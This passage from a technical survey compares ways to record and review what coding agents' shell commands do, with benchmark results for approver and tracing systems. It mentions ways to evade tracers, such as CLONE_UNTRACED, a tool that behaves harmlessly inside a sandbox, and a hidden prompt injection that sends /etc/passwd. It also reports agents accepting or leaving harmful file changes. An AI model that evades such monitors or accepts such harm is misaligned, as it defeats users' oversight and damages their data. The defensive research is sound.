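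The profile also blocks io_uring, so an agent's command can't use it to bypass a system call tracer. But when Docker's filter refuses a call, `strace --seccomp-bpf` isn't notified of the attempt. For example, if an agent's script tries to mount a disk inside the container, ordinary `strace` records the refused `mount` call, but the faster `--seccomp-bpf` option leaves it out.

An administrator can relax the restrictions. Van Stijn's code change *seccomp* made Docker's profile allow `bpf` for containers with `CAP_BPF`, and `perf_event_open`, which tracing tools also use, for those with `CAP_PERFMON`. Giving the agent's container these capabilities would be risky, because the agent's commands could then also load eBPF programs into the kernel that the container shares with the host. It is safer to run the recorder on the host and limit it to the container's cgroup.

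Users of a hosted sandbox usually have no access to the host. Houssel and colleagues describe ptrace as the only remaining way to capture kernel activity there, and mention Alastor, a research system that uses `strace` in serverless containers. inotify and file scans also work in hosted sandboxes, but they record less. Some providers give each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An eBPF recorder can work in one if the user has root and the provider's kernel includes the necessary features.

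### On a Mac

macOS has a ptrace call, but it can't stop a program at each system call, so `strace` has no direct counterpart. DTrace, an older tracing tool, can record system calls, but it needs root, and System Integrity Protection stops it from tracing Apple's own programs, including `/bin/rm`. A user would have to weaken that protection to get a useful record.

Endpoint Security is the closest replacement. It reports when processes start or exit and when they open, create, rename or delete files, and it identifies the process responsible. It can make a program wait for the recorder's approval before some operations. It doesn't report ordinary network connections, so recording those requires a separate network extension.

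A developer who wants to distribute an Endpoint Security recorder needs three things:

- an entitlement from Apple, which is a permission tied to the signed program and available only on request;
- root rights for the running program;
- the user's consent to Full Disk Access in the system settings.

If the developer packages the recorder as a system extension, the user must also approve the extension. The entitlement is the hardest requirement for a small open-source project because Apple can refuse to grant it.

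`eslogger`, a command-line tool included since macOS 13, already has the entitlement, so developers who use it don't have to apply for one. It prints Endpoint Security events as JSON. The user still has to run it with `sudo` and grant Full Disk Access to the terminal. The command `sudo eslogger exec fork exit create rename unlink` records processes and several kinds of file change, but not writes to existing files unless the user adds `write` or `close` to the list. The tool reports on the whole machine, so the recorder has to follow the process tree to pick out the agent's events. Apple doesn't promise to keep the output format stable, so `eslogger` is better suited to a personal setup than to a product.

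FSEvents works from an ordinary account but leaves out folders that the account can't access. A file scan may need the user's permission for protected folders such as Documents. If the project doesn't need Apple's development tools, the agent can also run in a Linux virtual machine on the Mac, where the user can be root and use the Linux tracers.

### Windows, with and without WSL2

ETW is built into Windows and carries events from both the kernel and applications. A program with administrator rights can start a session that records processes, file operations and network connections, with process IDs. Microsoft doesn't have to approve the program, so ETW is easier to use in a small project than Endpoint Security. Members of the Performance Log Users group can also run some sessions, but only administrators and system services can run the traditional kernel session. ETW's buffers can overflow,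 as an eBPF buffer can, so a recorder should check the session's count of lost events.

ReadDirectoryChangesW needs only permission to list the watched folder. Reading the USN journal through a volume normally requires administrator rights, as does creating a shadow copy (a Windows snapshot).

WSL2 has a real Linux kernel, and its users can normally become root with `sudo`. `strace` works as it does on any Linux machine. eBPF and Linux Audit depend on the options Microsoft built the kernel with, so users should check for BTF and audit support. All Linux distributions installed under WSL2 share this kernel and therefore its audit rules.

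A Linux tracer under WSL2 doesn't record what Windows programs do. If the agent runs `powershell.exe` from its Linux shell, the tracer can record the launch but not the files PowerShell deletes, because those deletions go through the Windows kernel. inotify also misses changes that Windows programs make under `/mnt/c`, where WSL2 mounts the Windows disk. Recording an agent that uses both systems would require a Windows recorder as well, or a scan of the shared files after each command.

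### One ptrace tracer per process

If `strace` is recording an agent's shell and the agent runs `gdb ./server` to investigate a crash, `gdb` fails with a permission error because `strace` is already tracing the program. The agent may not recognise the cause and may waste several turns trying to repair the debugger.

Some tests fail in the same way because LeakSanitizer, a tool that finds memory leaks in C and C++ programs, uses ptrace itself when the program ends. Under `strace`, it reports a fatal error, so a test can fail even though the code is correct. For these commands, the user has to switch the recorder off or use one that doesn't depend on ptrace. eBPF recorders don't occupy the tracer slot, and several can run at once.

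Houssel and colleagues warn that a malicious process can block a `ptrace` recorder by tracing a command's process first. This mainly affects recorders that attach later, because a recorder that launches the shell normally traces each descendant from the start. However, a program can create a child with the flag `CLONE_UNTRACED`, which stops `strace` from following the child automatically.

`strace` has a few other side effects. By default, it replaces the agent software as the traced command's parent, which can cause a program that checks its parent to misbehave. The `-D` option avoids this. With `--seccomp-bpf`, `strace` kills any traced processes still running when it exits, so that none keeps a filter without a tracer. As a result, a development server started by the agent stops when the recording does. If another tracer is already attached to `strace`, the seccomp option may fail, in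 which case `strace` pauses the command at every system call.

### Audit rules and Microsoft Defender

Linux Audit's rules apply to the whole machine, which causes conflicts between programs. A recorder that adds a rule to log every file opening also fills the log that a company's security team uses. If the recorder clears all the rules when it exits, it removes the security software's rules too. An administrator can make the rules immutable, but then nobody can add the recorder's rules until the next reboot.

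Microsoft's security software for Linux servers, Defender for Endpoint, used auditd to collect events before moving to eBPF. According to Microsoft's *Use eBPF-based sensor for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux*, the move reduces problems such as rule conflicts between applications, excessive log entries and the overhead of monitoring opened files. Some customers had excluded busy processes from monitoring because the audit logs were filling their disks. Microsoft gives no measurements, but its reasons are consistent with the slowdowns and large records that the independent tests of auditd found.

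Defender enabled eBPF by default in version 101.23082.0006 and dropped auditd in version 101.2408.0000. On machines with immutable audit rules, the old rules stayed in effect until a reboot. Customers also couldn't transfer their auditd exclusions to the new sensor.

eBPF brought problems of its own. Microsoft warns of possible kernel panics on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.1 with SAP software, and of hangs or panics with two kernel builds for Oracle Linux 8.8. The kernel's check of an eBPF program doesn't protect against faults in the kernel code that the program relies on. A developer of a recorder should therefore test it on each supported distribution.

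If a machine can't run the eBPF sensor, Defender switches to Netlink, a channel through which the kernel reports process events. Defender can still see when programs start and end, but may miss deletions, renames and network connections. A recorder for coding agents could use the same fallback if it tells the user which effects are missing from the record.

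## Which combinations have been tried on coding agents?

Researchers have built several recorders for coding agents, and some combine a tracer with snapshots. Whether a recorder suits everyday use depends partly on how many commands agents run and how long those commands take.

### How agents use the shell

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their own work. The median session had 25 tool calls, but a few very long sessions raised the average to 101. One session in a hundred had at least 1,438 calls. Running commands was the most common tool use in both agents. In Codex, about three quarters of the timed calls started a shell command.

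Other counts are similar. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls on GitHub, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot agent. Sessions averaged 45.6 calls, of which 37.4% involved the shell, or about 17 per session. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-programming tasks, six recent models averaged between 14 and 26 shell commands per session. A recorder will therefore probably have to handle around 20 commands in an ordinary session, and occasionally more than a thousand.

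Zhu and colleagues found that the median shell command in Claude Code took less than a second. Calls that lasted over a minute made up 4.9% of Claude Code's tool calls but 92% of the total tool time. Some of these long calls weren't shell commands, because the agent also uses tool calls to start subagents and ask the user questions.

The Codex data show more clearly that long commands matter. Codex can leave a command running in the background and return to it later with a `write_stdin` call. These follow-up calls accounted for 89% of the execution time that Codex reported. A recorder that compares files whenever a tool call returns may therefore do so while a build is still running.

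None of these sources reports how many files a command touches. Dong and colleagues found that most checkpoints followed read-only steps, which suggests that the typical command changes few files, although a single install can create tens of thousands.

The environment around those files can be large. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes tests of Claude Code in container images of 2.9 to 17.3 GB. At the 500 MB per second assumed earlier, hashing the largest image would take 35 seconds, which is too long to repeat after each command. Archiving only the workspace can also be slow. In *RippleCP* (2026), compressed checkpoints averaged 14 MB but took 4.4 seconds to create and 9.7 seconds to restore. Creating one for each of 20 commands would add about 88 seconds to a session.

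### Checkpoints in agent products

Claude Code's checkpoints leave out most changes made by shell commands. Two other agents go further, according to a comparison in *Safe to Resume?* (2026). One is Cline, which works inside a code editor and automatically makes a checkpoint after every file modification and every terminal command. The user can restore the project files, the task history or both.

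When enabled, Hermes makes checkpoints before it changes files and before it runs commands that it recognises as destructive. Like a command filter, it may miss a destructive command that looks harmless, such as `make clean`. Hermes also makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each conversation turn, so a user can't return to a state between two commands in the same turn. By default, it skips files larger than 10 MB and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

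Products of this kind typically store copies of files or use a shadow Git repository, which records versions of the workspace without changing the project's own Git history. They rely on state diffing of only the project, so they have the coverage gaps described earlier.

### How Caper works

Wu and colleagues developed Caper, which combines a snapshot, a trace and a file comparison. It runs each command first and then uses the record of its effects to decide whether to keep the result. The agent works in a Docker container without network access. Each command goes through five steps:

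1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container and scans the workspace.
2. It runs the command under `strace -f`, with a time limit, and holds back the output.
3. It scans the workspace again and writes a short report of the effects.
4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It decides whether to allow or block the command and gives a reason.
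5. If the approver allows the command, Caper deletes the snapshot, keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper starts a new container from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, so its side effects don't occur twice.

The file comparison provides the report's list of changed files and shows the old and new text of small ones. `strace` provides the connection attempts, reads of credential files and the processes responsible. When the container starts, Caper does a trial run to find which files the shell and tracer always open, and later removes these accesses from the trace.

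Caper's reports have a target size of at most 4 KB and a hard limit of 8 KB. When Caper shortens a report, it includes counts of the events it left out so the approver knows the report is incomplete. On the SABER safety benchmark, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the median raw trace.

### Tests with hidden harm

In each of the 682 SABER tasks tested, an ordinary development request can lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. The agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks without an approver and in 6.7% with Caper. With six other systems, the rate was between 14.8% and 21.2%. Five of these judged only text such as the request and the command. One of them, Claude Code's Auto Mode, uses a model to approve commands. The sixth, YoloFS, stages file changes for review.

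Wu and colleagues had corrected SABER's rules for detecting harm because they counted some harmless actions as harmful, such as writing a script without running it. Caper also led under the original rules, with a harm rate of 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the best alternative. But Caper made the agent less productive. The agent completed 48.6% of the tasks without harm when it used Caper, compared with 57.4% when it had no approver.

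In a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, the harm is inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. For example, the user asks the agent to deploy with `./tool`, a compiled program that also replaces the source code in `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | Tasks with harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
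|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers then varied the information that Caper's approver received:

| Information besides the conversation | Tasks with harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
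| Observed effects without file contents | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Observed effects with file contents | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver couldn't see a command's effects, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless tools. A record of what the command had done let it tell harmful tools from harmless ones. The file contents mattered only when a tool overwrote a file. Without them, 10 overwriting tasks ended in harm instead of 3, compared with 4 deletion tasks instead of 5. A list of paths shows which files were deleted, but it doesn't distinguish an overwritten file from any other changed file.

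All the harm in YoloFS-Ext is deleted or overwritten files, which a file comparison could detect without `strace`. The trace is more useful for leaks, which a file comparison misses. On SABER's information-leak tasks, Caper reduced the rate of harm from 27.2% to 4.3%. The trace probably helped, but none of the variations removed only `strace`, so how much it contributed is unknown.

### Half a second per command

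For an allowed command, the median snapshot took 347 milliseconds, the two scans 134, tracing 14 and deleting the snapshot 15, for a total of about half a second. Restoring the snapshot after a blocked command took almost another second. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, but a user who only wanted a record could do without it.

The 14-millisecond figure for tracing doesn't apply to long builds. The median command took 81 milliseconds under `strace`, and 95% took less than 832 milliseconds. At the delay per call that *SysComb* measured, about 1,200 system calls would add 14 milliseconds, and a build can make many more. Grayson and colleagues found that `strace` tripled the time of a gcc compile. If Caper slowed a two-minute build as much, the build would take about four minutes longer, and the half second for the snapshot and scans would hardly matter.

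Several other limits affect everyday use. Without network access, `npm install` fails unless the user makes an exception for the package registry. A command that starts a development server in the background may run until the time limit, because `strace -f` normally waits for all descendant processes to finish. Caper also deletes the snapshot as soon as the approver allows a command, so a user who notices a mistake later can't restore the old files. Keeping the snapshots would probably take little space, since the median snapshot added 407 bytes.

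Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tool could detect the sandbox and run harmlessly there, or spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes such an attacker.

### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues use a file system, YoloFS, instead of a tracer. It sits between the agent and the user's files. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes.

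YoloFS resembles an overlay but doesn't slow down as saved states accumulate. OverlayFS also normally copies a whole file when a program renames it. YoloFS avoids that copy by storing file contents separately from file names. It records changes in a journal and adds a marker after each command, so the entries between two consecutive markers show what one command changed and where to find the earlier versions. The agent can return to any marker, and can undo the return if it was a mistake.

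YoloFS can also control reads. If a command tries to open an SSH key and the user has set the key's folder to "ask", YoloFS makes the command wait for the user's answer. The journal records the user's answer and any access that a rule blocked. It doesn't list permitted reads, processes or network connections.

In a test with a 1 GB file, YoloFS read and wrote at most 2% more slowly than ext4, the usual Linux file system. OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. A package install could give different results because it creates thousands of small files. YoloFS needs its own kernel module, which supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0.

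The researchers also gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden side effects and showed it the file changes after each command. It reversed the damage in eight tasks and treated the changes as a normal part of the task in the other three. For example, it accepted the changes when an installer replaced `config.json` and `.env`. The user's real files were safe in all 11 tasks because nobody had committed the changes.

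AgentFS, a commercial project, also isolates an agent's file changes. Its developer, Turso, says it stores everything in a single SQLite database and records every file operation, so the user can search the history.

### The record and its judge

YoloFS's harm rate on the hidden-harm tasks was 35.3% and Caper's was 7.8%. The difference has more to do with who judged the record than with what it contained. In the YoloFS runs, the agent received a summary of the file changes after every command and could reverse them. It reversed changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36, it reversed nothing despite having the summaries, and 33 ended in harm.

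Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must judge a command before its effects become permanent. Their results only partly support this, because the two systems also used different models as judges. GPT-5.6 Luna approved Caper's commands, while GLM-5.3-Flash judged its own work in the YoloFS runs. When the researchers gave Caper's report to a weaker approver, 33.3% of the tasks ended in harm, almost as many as with YoloFS. The judge's ability may therefore matter as much as its independence or the timing of its decision.

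Caper's report also contained more detail, but this probably explains little of the gap, since harm rose only to 13.7% without the file contents.

The test also left out two of YoloFS's safeguards, the permission prompts and the user's chance to reject staged changes. The researchers reproduced only its summaries and undo commands, in their own container. The missing prompts matter especially on SABER, where some tasks involve secrets that nobody can take back once the agent has sent them. The researchers also counted a task as harmful if the staged files were damaged, although a real user could still have rejected the changes.

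How much this final review would help is uncertain, and neither set of tests used human reviewers. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But those prompts show a command, and people may be more careful when they see a list of deleted files.

### Three eBPF recorders

AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe record what an agent's commands do from inside the kernel. None of them saves old file contents, so they are useful for review and attribution but not for undoing changes.

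AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, records process starts, opened files and network connections in the agent's process tree. It also reads the agent's exchanges with its language model and connects them to later actions using the process tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching file names or addresses. In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction to send `/etc/passwd` to a server. AgentSight condensed the 521 recorded events into 37, and a second model identified the attack from those.

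Cui and colleagues designed Agent-Warden to follow an agent's influence through files, using the marks described earlier. It records when processes start and end, and successful reads, writes and renames of ordinary files, but it doesn't record network connections.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. It numbers each exchange with the language model and attaches that number to the processes, files and network connections that result. Suppose an agent adds an hourly task to cron, the Linux scheduler, and then exits. An hour later, cron runs the agent's script, which connects to an attacker's server. AgentSight misses the connection because cron isn't a descendant of the agent. AgentLoupe finds the number on the script file and traces the connection back to the original request. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a number wrongly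 or fails to attach one.

All three appear to add little overhead. Zheng and colleagues ran three Claude Code tasks three times each and measured overheads of 3.4% for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. On similar tasks, Bao and colleagues measured 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% for AgentLoupe, and 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight. The compile is the most informative task because the agent spends much of the other two waiting for the model. AgentLoupe didn't measurably slow the compile when the passing of numbers was switched off, so that feature caused nearly all of the 7.7%.

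Agent-Warden's developers measured its overhead with an artificial workload, a program that created processes and read, wrote and renamed files in 1,000 cycles. Its two versions lengthened the run by 0.2% and 1.1% on a 16-core x86 machine and by 3.5% on an 8-core ARM machine.

None of the three papers measures event loss. Zheng and colleagues describe filtering in the kernel as a way to avoid losing data, but don't report how many events were missed. AgentLoupe marks incomplete messages between the agent and the model, but its developers don't report how many system events it lost. Agent-Warden succeeded in its file-tracking test, which shows that it can follow a short chain of events but doesn't show whether it can keep up with a build that produces many events.

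Agent-Warden's overhead test also used a light load. Without the recorder, the 1,000 cycles took 1.57 seconds on the x86 machine. If each cycle produces about six events, that is roughly 3,800 events per second. The fastest collector that Machado and colleagues tested kept up with about 430,000 events per second.

None of the three papers lists deletions among the operations it records, which may be a more basic gap. Zhong and colleagues found that deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations in the incidents and attacks they studied, second only to overwriting at 44%. If `make` starts `rm` to delete a folder, a recorder without a deletion hook shows that `rm` ran but not which files it removed. A developer could add the hook, but would then need to test the recorder again on commands that delete thousands of files.

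### The five systems compared

| System | Mechanisms | Effects recorded | Overhead | Event-loss test | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caper | ptrace, container snapshot, file comparison | workspace changes, processes, connection attempts, reads of secrets | 0.5 s per allowed command, plus 3.2 s for the approver | none, but ptrace makes the command wait | access to Docker |
| YoloFS | staged files with a saved state per command, access rules | file changes with old content, access decisions | up to 2% slower reads and writes of a large file | none, but every change passes through the file system | administrator |
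| AgentSight | eBPF | processes, opened files, connections, exchanges with the model | 0.4–4.9% | none | administrator |
| Agent-Warden | eBPF | processes, file reads, writes and renames | 0.2–3.5% | none | administrator |
| AgentLoupe | eBPF | processes, opened and written files, connections, exchanges with the model | 4.5–8.0% | none | administrator |

How much the overhead matters depends on how long the command runs. Caper's half second more than triples the time of a 0.2-second command, while AgentLoupe's 7.7% would add only 15 milliseconds. On a five-minute build, AgentLoupe would add 23 seconds, and `strace` could add ten minutes if it slowed the build as much as it did the gcc compile.

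Caper's permissions are broader than they look, because access to Docker normally gives a user the equivalent of administrator rights on the host. Docker's rootless mode avoids this, but Caper's published tests don't cover that mode.
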